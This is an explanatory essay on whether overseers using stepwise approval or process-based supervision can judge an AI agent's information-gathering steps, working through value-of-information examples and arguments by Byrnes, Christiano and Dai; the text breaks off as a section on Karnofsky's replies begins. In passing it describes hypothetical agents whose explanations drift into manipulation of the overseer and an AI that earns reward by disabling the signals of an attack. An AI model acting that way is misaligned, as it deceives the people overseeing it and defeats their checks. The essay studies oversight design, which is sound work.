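# Can overseers approve information-gathering actions whose value they cannot see?

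## Stepwise approval and the value of information

An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task by choosing one action after another, such as running a command, reading the output, or sending an email. In stepwise approval, an overseer (a person who may have AI tools to help her) judges each step the agent proposes by how useful it looks, before anyone has seen its result. The method is most appealing where mistakes are serious or results take years to arrive. It has difficulty with steps whose only purpose is to find something out.

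Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes such a step in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. An agent is working on cheaper lidar, the laser ranging sensor that many self-driving cars carry. It says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a certain kind of laser pulse under the official rules, and it proposes to buy the American national standard on laser safety for $225. If the agent is really unsure, the purchase is worthwhile, because $225 is very little compared with the cost of designing a product that breaks the law. If it has already worked out the rule from other things it has read, the $225 is wasted. The overseer can ask herself whether she would be unsure, and she can read the agent's statement that it is, but she can't determine from either whether the agent already knows the rule.

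Buying the standard is an information-gathering action, a step that an agent takes mainly for what it reveals. Tests, measurements, experiments and questions are also information-gathering actions. The value of information of such a step is how much better the later decision should turn out, on average, with the result than without it. This value depends on what the agent does not know yet, and the agent may be the only one who can say what that is.

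### From approval-directed agents to process-based supervision

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea of building an agent around approval in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital. In the essay, an agent called Arthur estimates how an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh does not have to actually rate every action. Arthur can make a choice in a second by predicting the rating Hugh would give if he could spend hours on it and use computers and assistants. Christiano also allows this hypothetical Hugh to use hindsight, which later versions of the idea do not.

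An ordinary goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good after long study. Christiano acknowledges that this limits Arthur's decisions to the level of whichever of the two is less able, because a move has to look good to both. To judge tests, Hugh has to be good at knowing what Arthur does not know.

The essay comes close to this difficulty in an example about a bridge. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across. He thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and he believes Hugh knows for sure whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the action that is in fact best 1 and every other action 0. Then Arthur drives, because driving is 99% likely to be the best action and a collapse would lower his rating no more than needless caution would. One remedy Christiano proposes is for Hugh to rate actions by what was best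 given Arthur's information, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. The same rule would be right for tests, because Hugh should approve if Arthur stops to inspect the bridge, even if Hugh already knows it is sound. But Hugh can apply the rule only if he can see what Arthur knows. Christiano hoped to make this possible by giving Hugh the time and resources to understand Arthur's thinking, or by keeping that thinking comprehensible.

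By 2022 a broader version of the idea was called process-based supervision. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, explains it using the example of a system that advises on business decisions. Its designers could train it on business returns, so that it learns actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a supervisor who has AI tools to examine each one thoroughly. Ought prefers foresight for two reasons. Plans that take decades supply no results to train on, and a capable system trained on a measure of success will eventually find ways to raise the measure without succeeding. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, describes a strict form of the approach that trains each step only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of its usefulness.

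The alternative to stepwise approval is outcome feedback, which rewards the agent based on what happened after it took the step. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, describes the common form as a single score for the whole attempt, often based only on whether the final answer is correct. Such a score is hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy, but it doesn't directly show which steps helped. If buying the laser standard leads to a lawful design and a better score, training makes such purchases more likely, even if nobody understood why the agent needed the document. But it may take a great many projects to distinguish the effect of one $225 purchase from the effects of everything else the agent did.

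*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school mathematics. Models that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3% for models that learned to imitate worked human solutions. But among solutions that reached the correct answer, about 12% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained a faulty step, compared with under 4% for the best process-based method.

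That is a good result for judging steps, but it transfers poorly to tests. The annotators had a correct solution in front of them when they marked whether each step was right. A proposal to buy a document is not right or wrong in that sense, because an overseer has to forecast what the document will be worth without an answer key.

### Approval as a gate and approval as a training reward

An overseer's judgement can be used as a gate or as a training reward. A gate permits or blocks the steps of an agent whose training is over. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes this as the usual safety measure in software for building agents. The software classifies each proposed action and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. When the judgement is used as a training reward, the agent is trained to maximise the overseer's rating.

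Approval gates are common, and in practice many let most requests through. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, and the company suspects that many of them click by reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most of the single-action prompts by default on the company's individual and team subscriptions. The approval and rejection rates do not separate tests from other actions, but they suggest that a programming agent will usually be allowed to run one quick test, and that a plan with a week of experiments will meet more resistance.

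Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* uses approval as a training signal. Most of the time, the system takes the action its learning algorithm proposes. Occasionally, it instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it with the help of AI assistants. Training pushes the algorithm towards actions that would score well. The algorithm chooses every action as though it will be scored, so a small number of ratings shapes everything the agent does. Christiano's hopes for the scheme depend partly on the AI being nearly as good at explaining why it wants to do something as it is at choosing what to do.

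Approval poses different risks to information-gathering when it is a gate on the agent's actions than when it is the training reward. Behind a gate, the agent's proposals still come from its own competence. If outcome feedback taught it to check its work, it will keep asking to do so, and the worst a poor overseer can do is say no. When approval is the training reward, the overseer's blind spots also affect what the agent thinks of proposing. A company can also train an agent on outcomes and then put a gate in front of it, so a complaint about "human approval" is hard to assess without knowing whether the approval is a gate or a reward.

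### Exploration and active learning

An agent that chooses repeatedly can exploit, by taking the option that looks best given what it knows, or explore, by taking an option that looks worse in order to learn from it.

Suppose an agent has ten similar jobs to do and two methods to choose from. Method A earns 10 on every job. Method B is untried and equally likely to earn 14 on every job or 4 on every job, so its average is 9. For a single job, A would be the better choice, but with ten, the agent should try B once. If B earns 14, the agent keeps using it and collects 140 in total. If B earns 4, the agent returns to A for the other nine jobs and collects 94. These totals average 117, compared with 100 for an agent that never tries B.

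Trying B lowers the expected immediate return from 10 to 9, but an overseer giving stepwise approval can also consider later returns. If she looks ahead over all ten jobs and shares the agent's doubt about B, she will approve. An overseer who believes that B earns a steady 9 will refuse, and she is right to, given her beliefs. She and the agent agree about B's average return and disagree only about how uncertain it is.

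In training, "exploration" also refers to the algorithm varying the agent's behaviour to test what earns reward. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a study of agents that learn when to defer to a human, the training procedure picked 10% of actions at random. These actions often reduced reward, for example when the agent went ahead although asking would have been safer. Nobody approves random variations like these one at a time, but ratings given afterwards determine which ones training keeps.

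Outcome feedback can reinforce behavior that no person thought to reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on whether its final answers were correct and in the required format, and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Its researchers suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. During training, the model began verifying its work and trying alternative approaches, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Checking one's own work is a low-effort form of information-gathering, and here it increased without anyone rating individual checks. This result does not show whether human ratings would have held it back.

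Active learning is more deliberate than exploration, because the learner picks the query that it expects to teach it most. For example, when guessing a number between 1 and 100 with yes-or-no questions, the best question splits the remaining candidates in half, so a sensible first question is whether the number is above 50. If the guesser has already ruled out everything above 20, asking about 50 would teach it nothing, and the best question is whether the number is above 10. An onlooker who understands the game but does not know what the guesser has ruled out will still rate the question about 50 highest.

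Some queries avoid this problem. Christiano mentions a program that could learn to predict which of two methods its programmer would pick for the next step of an optimisation, and could also decide when to request more examples. It would be asking the overseer for her own opinion, which she can give immediately. Approval is harder when the agent must spend resources to learn something about the world, and the overseer has only the agent's word that it needs the information.

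### How an overseer misses the value of a test

Sometimes the overseer thinks she already knows enough. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that a fast grab at the top item will topple the stack. The human operator cannot see this. She puts the chance of a hidden hazard at 30%, and values a grab at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her, slightly better than stopping. She would let the grab proceed even if the robot asked her to step in, because she would decide using the beliefs she held before the request. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot does not ask, and the dangerous grab goes ahead.

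In Tong's example, the robot has the knowledge and the operator skips the check, which reverses the roles in the lidar case. But an overseer shows the same habit of mind if she rates a proposed test purely on her prior beliefs and so gives no weight to the fact that the agent proposed it.

The overseer may instead know that she lacks the answer but not realize that the question matters. Byrnes imagines an agent that is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The overseer does not know the history of the design, so she cannot tell whether anything depends on that temperature.

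In the lidar case, by contrast, anyone can see why a legal limit on laser intensity matters to the project. But the overseer may not know the limit herself, and she cannot tell whether the agent knows it. This is private uncertainty, meaning gaps in the agent's knowledge that the overseer cannot observe, whether or not the agent is aware of them.

These problems have different remedies. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief, and a briefing can supply the history of a project, though this takes the overseer's time. Private uncertainty is harder to deal with because the obvious source of information about it is the agent's own report. Byrnes points out that an agent that trains on the overseer's ratings learns to write whatever report scores best, whether or not it is honest.

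Whichever of these is at work, two failures can follow. The first is refusal, where the overseer rejects a test that is worth running. The second is non-selection, where she rates useful and useless tests alike, so training gives the agent no reason to choose the useful one. For example, an agent might have a choice of ten documents on laser safety, each at about $200, of which only one would resolve what it is unsure about. An overseer who finds all ten purchases reasonable and scores each of them 8 out of 10 never refuses anything, but her ratings don't steer the agent towards the right document. It may still pick well out of habits it acquired elsewhere.

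Refusal can happen at a gate or in training, and it leaves a record that someone can examine later. Non-selection arises in training, and an agent affected by it can still have a record containing only approved, sensible-looking tests. A high approval rate is therefore evidence that refusal is infrequent, but it is not evidence against non-selection.

Byrnes expects agents that train on stepwise approval to have particular trouble gathering information. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people find plans easier to evaluate than to produce, which would let an overseer approve many tests she would never have proposed. A third position accepts the loss of some useful tests, because nobody else can check the purpose of a test whose value only the agent can see.

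## When two parties put different values on the same test

An overseer and an agent can both use decision theory to calculate the value of a test correctly and still get different answers, because the value depends on what each of them already believes. A small example with made-up numbers can show when this difference leads the overseer to refuse good tests and when it leads her to approve bad ones.

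### The value of information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the standard method for a business that can pay for evidence before it acts. The decision maker starts with the expected payoff of each action on her present beliefs and notes the best one. She then goes through every result the test might produce, works out what she would believe after it, and notes the best expected payoff on those new beliefs. She averages these payoffs, weighting each result by how likely it looks now. Then:

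value of information = expected best payoff with the result − best expected payoff without it

A test's net gain is its payoff minus its cost, so both have to be in the same units, though not necessarily money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that the director of a clinic could count both in patients cured.

If a test would settle the question completely, the formula gives the value of perfect information. The decision analyst Ronald Howard described this as the most anyone should pay a clairvoyant for the answer. No real test of the same question can be worth more, so a decision maker can turn down any test that costs more without looking at how it works.

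A free test never lowers the expected payoff, so its value can't be negative. The value is zero only when one action is best whatever the result. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, which Torsell (2024) goes through step by step in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The test lets the decision maker pick the best action for each result, instead of one action to cover them all, and she can still pick the same action every time. Torsell finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

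In Good's proof, one person holds the beliefs, sees the result and makes the choice. Under stepwise approval, the overseer's beliefs may determine whether the test happens, while the agent's beliefs determine what happens afterwards.

### A test that settles the question

Suppose an agent must choose between a proven design, which pays 0.5 for certain, and a new design, which pays 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the chance that the new design works. Without a test, the best expected payoff is the larger of 0.5 and p. A perfect test would let the agent pick the new design exactly when it works and the proven one otherwise, for an expected payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5. The test is therefore worth the difference, which is 0.5 times the smaller of p and 1 − p.

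Frankel and Kamenica (2019) derive the same triangular function in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* for any choice between two actions where each is right in one of two possible situations. In this example, the function peaks at 0.25 when the new design is as likely to work as not, and falls in a straight line to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

The overseer thinks the new design has a 10% chance of working, so a perfect test is worth 0.05 to her. The agent has private evidence from earlier in the project. There is a 20% chance that this evidence raises the agent's estimate to 40%, and an 80% chance that it lowers it to 2.5%. These average to 10%, so the overseer's estimate is right for someone who hasn't seen the evidence. The test is worth 0.2 to the agent if its estimate is 40%, and 0.0125 if its estimate is 2.5%.

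Suppose running the test lowers the payoff by 0.1. If the overseer never allows it, the net gain is 0. If she always allows it, the average result is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. If the agent tests only when its evidence puts p at 0.4, the average result is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = +0.02. An overseer who can't tell the two situations apart does best to refuse, so she misses the average gain of 0.02.

If the test reduces the payoff by only 0.03, the same ignorance has the opposite effect. Always testing still gains 0.02 on average, so the overseer allows every test, even though four out of five are a waste. Testing only at 0.4 would gain 0.034.

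If her judgement is used as a training reward, she scores the expensive test at −0.05 and the cheap one at +0.02. Each test gets the same score whether the agent is at 0.4 or at 0.025. The expensive test is a case of refusal, and the cheap one is a case of non-selection.

It makes no difference here whether the overseer or the agent chooses the design. Without the test, both would pick the proven one, even if the agent is at 0.4. After a perfect test, they would agree.

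### Why she does not undervalue a perfect test on average

In the example so far, the agent's two valuations average 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.05, the same as the overseer's valuation. She undervalues the test when the agent has encouraging evidence and overvalues it when the evidence is discouraging, and these errors cancel on average.

Other numbers give a different result. Suppose the overseer thinks the new design has an even chance, and the agent's evidence puts p at either 0.05 or 0.95, with equal probability. The overseer values a perfect test at 0.25, so it approves the test at a cost of 0.1. The agent values the test at only 0.025 in either case, because it already has a good idea of the answer. If the agent will choose the design, running the test is a net loss of 0.075.

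The average error never goes the other way because the value of a perfect test is a concave function of p, so a straight line between any two points on its graph never lies above the graph. This value is the payoff with perfect information minus the best payoff without it. The first is a straight line in p, and the second is the larger of two straight lines, which bends upwards, so the difference bends downwards. The test's average value over the agent's possible beliefs is therefore no higher than its value at the average belief. Frankel and Kamenica show that this holds for any decision problem, however many actions and situations it has.

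This assumes what economists call a common prior, meaning that the overseer and the agent would agree if they had the same evidence. The overseer's belief is then the average of the beliefs the agent might hold, and the agent's private evidence can only reduce the average value of a perfect test. An overseer who goes by her own belief will therefore, if anything, overestimate the value of such tests on average.

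A test that the overseer approves at even odds is worth running if she insists on making the decision herself, but letting the agent decide without a test would be better. Choosing alone, she expects 0.5 without the test and 0.75 with it, or 0.65 after subtracting 0.1 for the test. If she let the agent choose without a test, it would pick the new design when it put that design's chance of working at 0.95 and the proven one when it put that chance at 0.05, for an average of 0.725.

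### A test that is sometimes wrong

Few real tests settle a question. Suppose instead that the test is 80% accurate, meaning it comes out favourable for 80% of designs that work and 20% of designs that don't.

At the overseer's belief of 0.1, the chance of a favourable result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Only 0.08 of that comes from designs that work, so after a favourable result she would put the chance of success at 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. That is below 50%, so she would still pick the proven design, and the test is worth nothing to her. A single test of this kind would have to be more than 90% accurate to be worth anything to her.

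If an agent believes the new design has a 0.4 chance of working, the chance of a favourable result is 0.44, of which 0.32 comes from designs that work. A favourable result would raise its belief to about 73%, and it would switch to the new design. The expected gain is 0.32 − 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the agent's initial belief were 0.025, the test would be worth nothing to it either.

So the test is worth 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 on average over the beliefs the agent might hold, but the overseer values it at zero. She now undervalues the test on average, although her belief about the design is as good as it can be without the agent's evidence. If running each test reduced the payoff by 0.01, approving every test would yield an average net gain of 0.01 per test, but she would refuse them all based on her own belief.

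The concavity argument fails because an imperfect test leaves some uncertainty. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the expected value of any test equals the expected reduction in the value of perfect information. For the overseer at 0.1, perfect information is worth 0.05 before the 80% test and, on average, still 0.05 after it. For the agent at 0.4, it is worth 0.20 before and, on average, 0.10 after. The value of the test is thus one concave function minus the average of another, and the difference need not be concave. For this test, the difference rises from zero at p = 0.2 to 0.15 at even odds, then falls back to zero at 0.8. It is zero everywhere outside that range, which is where the overseer goes wrong.

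The overseer could avoid the error if she knew what kinds of evidence the agent might have. She could then calculate the test's value under each belief the agent might hold and take the average. She could do better still if the agent told her its belief and she had reason to trust the report, though establishing that trust is itself difficult.

The agent's value of 0.10 for the test also depends on who chooses the design. If the overseer allows the test but makes that choice herself, using only her own belief and the result, a favourable result raises her belief to only 31%. She still picks the proven design, so the test is pointless. Refusing the test is then the right decision for her, but only because she would also ignore the agent's evidence when choosing the design.

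She may also think that the agent's 0.4 is a mistake, which breaks the assumption of a common prior. If the agent will be choosing the design, she expects it to switch after a favourable result, giving up a certain 0.5 for what she considers a 31% chance of 1. By her calculation, that loses 0.26 × 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.05 on average, so she would refuse the test even if it were free. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only a person who will act on her own beliefs. The agent would think she was failing to appreciate evidence, while she would consider her refusal a sensible precaution against an agent that will misread the result.

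### Two tests can be worth more than twice as much as one

At p = 0.1, a single 80% test is worth zero to the overseer, but two such tests with independent errors have positive value if she considers them together. Both come out favourable with probability 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.10, and her belief then rises to 64%, which is high enough to switch. The gain is 0.10 × (0.64 − 0.5) = 0.014.

The second test is needed only if the first comes out favourable, which happens 26% of the time. At 0.005 per test, the sequence has an expected cost of 0.005 × 1.26 = 0.0063 and a net gain of 0.0077. But an overseer who considers only what the first test could do by itself will refuse it, so neither test is run. If the first test had been run and come out favourable, she would have valued the second at about 0.054 and approved it.

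An overseer who looks ahead can count the follow-up test as part of the first test's usefulness. To do that, she has to know that the agent has a follow-up in mind, and she has to evaluate the whole sequence when the agent has asked her to approve only one step.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found the general form of this effect in 1984. They proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, so information that is useful at all must have increasing returns over some range. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives a simple explanation. When the number of actions is limited, each is best for a range of beliefs, and information that leaves the decision maker inside her present range is worthless. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity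 in the Value of Information*, list some consequences, including that people will not buy information in small quantities.

The effect disappears for someone who is exactly undecided, since even slight evidence can settle her choice. In the example, a test that is only 51% accurate is worth 0.005 at even odds and nothing at a probability of 0.1. An agent at 0.4 gets 0.10 from one 80% accurate test and 0.116 from two, so its returns are already diminishing at the second test, while the overseer gets nothing from one test. Chade and Schlee found the conditions for the effect fairly demanding, but concluded that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any reasonably general model.

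Whitmeyer's own result qualifies this more seriously. Suppose a decision maker measures information by how far she expects it to move her beliefs, using a suitable measure such as the reduction in entropy. If she can choose the best possible test of each size, even the first small amount of information has positive value. The design of the test matters because a test that gives a conclusive answer 10% of the time and no answer otherwise is worth 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 at p = 0.1, while the 80% test is worth nothing, although it carries more than twice as much information in bits. If the overseer is sceptical and will only judge one step at a time, the agent would do better to propose a test with a small chance of a decisive answer than one that always gives a vague answer, though it often won't have that choice.

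### Estimating the value when observations cost something

Similar problems come up in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a 2016 workshop), Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied an agent that sees how much reward it earned only if it accepts a deduction from its total. In the simplest version, the agent chooses among several options in each round, and in principle it should accept the deduction whenever the observation is worth more than the reward it gives up.

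Calculating this value exactly is feasible only in tiny problems. With n rounds and K options that each either succeed or fail when tried, the number of situations to consider grows in proportion to n^(2K). For six options and 10,000 rounds, that is around 10^48.

Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent stops observing too early if it decides whether to continue by estimating the value of just one more observation. A single observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so the estimate comes out too low, or zero. The overseer who refuses the first of two weak tests makes the same mistake, but here a program makes it about its own observations.

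They replaced the shortcut with a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best, multiplies that number by the fee, and compares the total with a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing permanently to the current best option. In simulations with fees of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the other methods, but it was more reliable across different fees. An overseer could use a similar rule by asking how many results like this one it would take to change the plan, and what they would cost in total.

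For tasks with many steps, Krueger and colleagues compared two imaginary agents, one that knows the reward in a particular situation and one that doesn't. The difference in their expected returns is an estimate of what the knowledge is worth. This estimate is zero for situations that no choice can avoid, such as the opening position in chess. They then multiply it by the number of attempts remaining, so an agent near the end of its task gathers little information. The estimates leave out the possibility of gathering more information later, so part of the original problem remains.

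An agent that never takes an informative action can get stuck. Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, describe a self-driving car that has to work out how considerate another driver is. If the manoeuvre it prefers reveals nothing about the other driver, its beliefs stay the same, so it keeps preferring that manoeuvre indefinitely. They add a bonus for informative actions, though a bonus can also reward gathering information that nobody needs. An overseer who refuses every test of an idea because she thinks it unlikely is stuck in the same way, since she never sees a result that could change her mind.

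### Which way the errors run

The table gives the value of each test, before subtracting its cost, to an overseer who relies on her own belief and to an agent that will choose the design itself.

| Test | Overseer's belief | Value to overseer | Agent's possible beliefs | Value to agent | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 or 0.025 | 0.20 or 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| Perfect | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
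| One 80% test | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 or 0.025 | 0.10 or 0 | 0.02 |
| One 80% test | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Two 80% tests | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.4 or 0.025 | 0.116 or 0 | 0.023 |

The overseer values a test at zero when she is confident that an idea will fail (or that it will work), the test is too weak to change her mind by itself, and she ignores whatever might follow it. Her estimate may then be too low but never too high, because a test is never worth less than zero to an agent that will act on its own beliefs. As a result, she systematically refuses worthwhile tests, and no wrongful approvals offset these refusals.

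When she is at even odds, she can only overestimate the test's value, because every test in this example is worth most at even odds. So she errs only by approving tests that the agent doesn't need. Between these extremes, and for perfect tests generally, she makes both kinds of mistake, and the price of the test determines which is more common.

Byrnes's two examples fall on different sides of this line. The $225 laser standard is a nearly perfect test of what the legal limit is. An overseer who doesn't know the limit will see plenty of value in buying the standard, so her likely mistake is to pay for a document whose contents the agent already knows. If she thinks the tempering temperature is very unlikely to matter, and the reply would be only the first of several facts the agent needs before it could change the design, she will see almost no value in emailing the bolt supplier. Her likely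 mistake is then to refuse, even though an email takes almost no effort.

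## The case that stepwise approval suppresses information-gathering

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023; retitled in 2025 to cover MONA), Byrnes agrees that stepwise approval solves the narrow safety problem it is meant to solve. But he objects that it does little about a harder one, in which an AI ends up with dangerous goals even though its training never rewarded dangerous behaviour. He objects more strongly that an agent trained this way will be bad at getting things done, and especially bad at choosing what to find out.

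The version he examines comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who took it mainly from Christiano. The agent thinks, proposes a step, carries it out and repeats. While it thinks, it is in a sealed environment where it can read a saved copy of the web but can't send messages or reach the live internet. For a small fraction of proposals, the overseer pauses the process to rate the step before it happens, perhaps against alternatives the agent also offers. Her rating adjusts only the thinking the agent did since its previous step.

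The safety benefit comes from that last rule. Byrnes worries that an agent will do something slightly underhand, such as gaining money or influence it should not have, get a better result because of it, and so learn to do it more. If ratings given after a real-world action never reinforce that action or the steps before it, training cannot reward the agent for the action's results.

The rule also removes the usual reward for gathering information. Suppose the agent buys the laser standard at step 40 and uses what it reads there to propose a much better design at step 41. The overseer rates step 41 highly, and training strengthens the thinking behind that step. The purchase gets none of this credit, because its reward depends only on how the overseer rated it at step 40, before anyone had opened the document.

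Research inside the sealed environment does not have this problem. If the agent notices that it is confused about something and looks it up in the saved web pages, its next proposal improves and earns a higher rating, so training reinforces looking things up. Byrnes expects this training to produce agents that are good at noticing their own confusion. His argument therefore applies to tests that need the outside world, such as purchases, emails, measurements and physical experiments.

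### An agent with no stake in the answer

Byrnes compares an agent trained this way to an employee who sincerely believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send, and that her boss will then judge whether the email looked like the right one to send. When the world doesn't end, she believes the same thing about the next email. She cares whether the recipient will reply only because her boss may have thought about that in advance.

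The agent Byrnes describes will ask the bolt supplier whichever question looks best to the overseer, whether that is about tempering temperatures or something else. This is stranger than managing an employee who doesn't care about the company, because even a lazy employee will meet her boss next week and have to deal with the supplier's reply when it comes. It is also stranger than asking an employee to justify every step, which Byrnes thinks would be annoying but probably workable.

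### One useful email in a million

The overseer may work hard on each audit, but she has not been doing the project. Byrnes numbers the lidar proposal 19.57.3.2, which suggests how much has happened before she sees it. A record of the earlier steps would be of limited help, because the agent may have spent five hours before each proposal thinking in a form that nobody can read. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the overseer ran it herself, unless each audit came close to redoing a substantial part of the work, which he doubts is practical.

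He uses the email to the bolt supplier to set a demanding criterion. The overseer must be able, in principle, to pick the email out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar-looking proposals as the only one that moves the project forward, not just confirm that it is a good idea.

He sets it so high because the agent is indifferent. An engineer who wants the airplane to fly looks for a useful question first, and her manager only has to check it. An agent with no interest in the airplane doesn't filter its questions this way, so all of the selection has to come from the ratings. Suppose there are a million questions it could send to suppliers, and the overseer can rule out 99% of them. The remaining 10,000 get equally good scores, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that matters.

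Unequal scores are worse than equal ones. If the temperature question gets 7 out of 10 because it looks a little odd, and a request for the supplier's safety certificates gets 8, training steers the agent away from the temperature question, even though the overseer might have been happy to permit either.

The criterion is too strict in one respect, since few projects have only one useful next question. If 500 of the 10,000 surviving questions were useful, an agent choosing among them at random would pick a useful one about once every 20 attempts. That rate might be tolerable for emails, but it would be close to useless for experiments that each take a month.

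### Whether the overseer would be unsure herself

In the lidar case, the overseer needs to know whether the agent is unsure about the legal limit, and more context would not be enough for her to find out. With help from her AI assistants, she can check whether she would be unsure herself. Byrnes calls this an imperfect proxy, and the overseer could be unsure when the agent is sure, or the reverse.

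The agent and the overseer may each know things the other doesn't. The agent has worked on the project from the start, while the overseer has more time and computing power to spend on the step, and a lifetime of human experience. She can't work out what the agent knows from a list of what it has read, because some insights come partly by chance.

The overseer may approve a purchase that the agent doesn't need, or reject one that it does need because she already knows the rule. A more thorough audit can make the second mistake more likely, because the extra hours and assistants widen the gap between what she knows and what the agent knows. She could correct for this by asking what an agent with less time would know, much as Hugh rates actions on Arthur's information in Christiano's bridge example, but she would have to guess the answer.

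The agent's own statement doesn't settle the matter, because training favours whatever text scores best and the overseer can't check what the agent privately knows. Byrnes responds to the question of why the agent would lie by asking why anyone would expect it not to. He expects the agent's explanations to really help the overseer at first, then become more elaborate and gradually turn into manipulation, and even disinformation where she can't check them.

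He concludes that this training can at best produce an agent whose proposals look to the overseer as if they might help an uncertain agent, rather than one that chooses tests because they resolve its own confusion.

If the argument is right, such an agent would run too few tests that answer its real questions, though it could still run more tests overall. For example, buying an official safety standard looks diligent, so an agent trained on an overseer's ratings might buy many official documents.

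### Mostly a claim about non-selection

The main problem in the lidar example is non-selection. The bolt email can fail either way, because the overseer may refuse it or approve it along with thousands of other emails that look just as reasonable.

Refusals also tend to become rarer during training, because an agent that gets low ratings for a type of test learns to stop proposing it. Someone who read only the records from late in training would find few refusals, even though earlier ones had taught the agent not to ask.

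Much of the argument no longer applies if the agent learned from outcomes and approval only screens its proposals. The overseer then only has to confirm that a proposal is sensible, which is the easier standard that Byrnes contrasts with his own. She may still block the email to the bolt supplier, but she does not have to find it among a million others.

### Christiano and Dai on actions nobody can explain

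Christiano defended a more general form of the worry in an earlier online exchange with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often comments on alignment proposals. They were discussing informed oversight, the requirement that an overseer be able to know whatever the agent knows that bears on its action. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. This would limit the agent to actions she understood, but Christiano planned to expand what she could understand over time by giving her better AI assistance, a process he calls amplification.

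Christiano asked Dai to suppose that some action X works well in practice, but the reason is very hard to discover. He thought such regularities might be very important to how people act intelligently. An overseer who rejects what she can't explain won't let the agent do X. Amplification might eventually enable her to explain it, but only once the agent is much more capable, and by then there will be subtler actions she can't explain.

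This is why he thought the rule would make the agent uncompetitive. If a model trained on past data can predict that X will turn out well and the overseer can't, her ratings give the agent no incentive to use that prediction. A developer who rewards results would therefore get a benefit from X that a developer who relies on her understanding would miss.

Dai suggested that the overseer could use the agent's explanation of its reasons as a hint. Christiano answered that the overseer will sometimes need hints about what is wrong with an action, which the agent proposing it has no reason to supply. That is a reason to have AI systems debate each other in front of her. He also thought that some of an agent's knowledge comes from complicated patterns in its training data and that hints would not be enough to expose it.

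Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't see from experience that X works and approve it for that reason. Christiano objected that the agent might know why X only appears to work. His example was an AI that has to protect its owner from attack and earns a reward whenever the owner sees no sign of one. It can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed the attack.

But Christiano also thought an overseer needs reasoning of the form "things like this have worked before". He argued that the agent becomes uncompetitive without it, but that using it brings back the risk of deception, even if the overseer never sees the result of the particular action she is rating. Dai was not wholly convinced. He pointed out that people take the same risk when they reason this way about their own decisions, and asked for an example of how the agent would be uncompetitive. Byrnes's lidar purchase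 would be one.

For tests, a track record helps more with refusal than with non-selection. An overseer who has seen 20 emails to suppliers pay off can reasonably approve the next one without understanding it. Her experience is about supplier emails in general, though, and it doesn't tell her which question the agent should ask. (Byrnes treats moves that no expert can explain as a separate cost, with AlphaGo's Move 37 as his example.)

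### Replies from Karnofsky and Shah

Byrnes and Karnofsky exchanged about 7,000 words of comments before Byrnes wrote his post, so Karnofsky was not answering the argument about information. But his comments, which the Alignment Forum collects under *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, include one case that comes close to addressing it.

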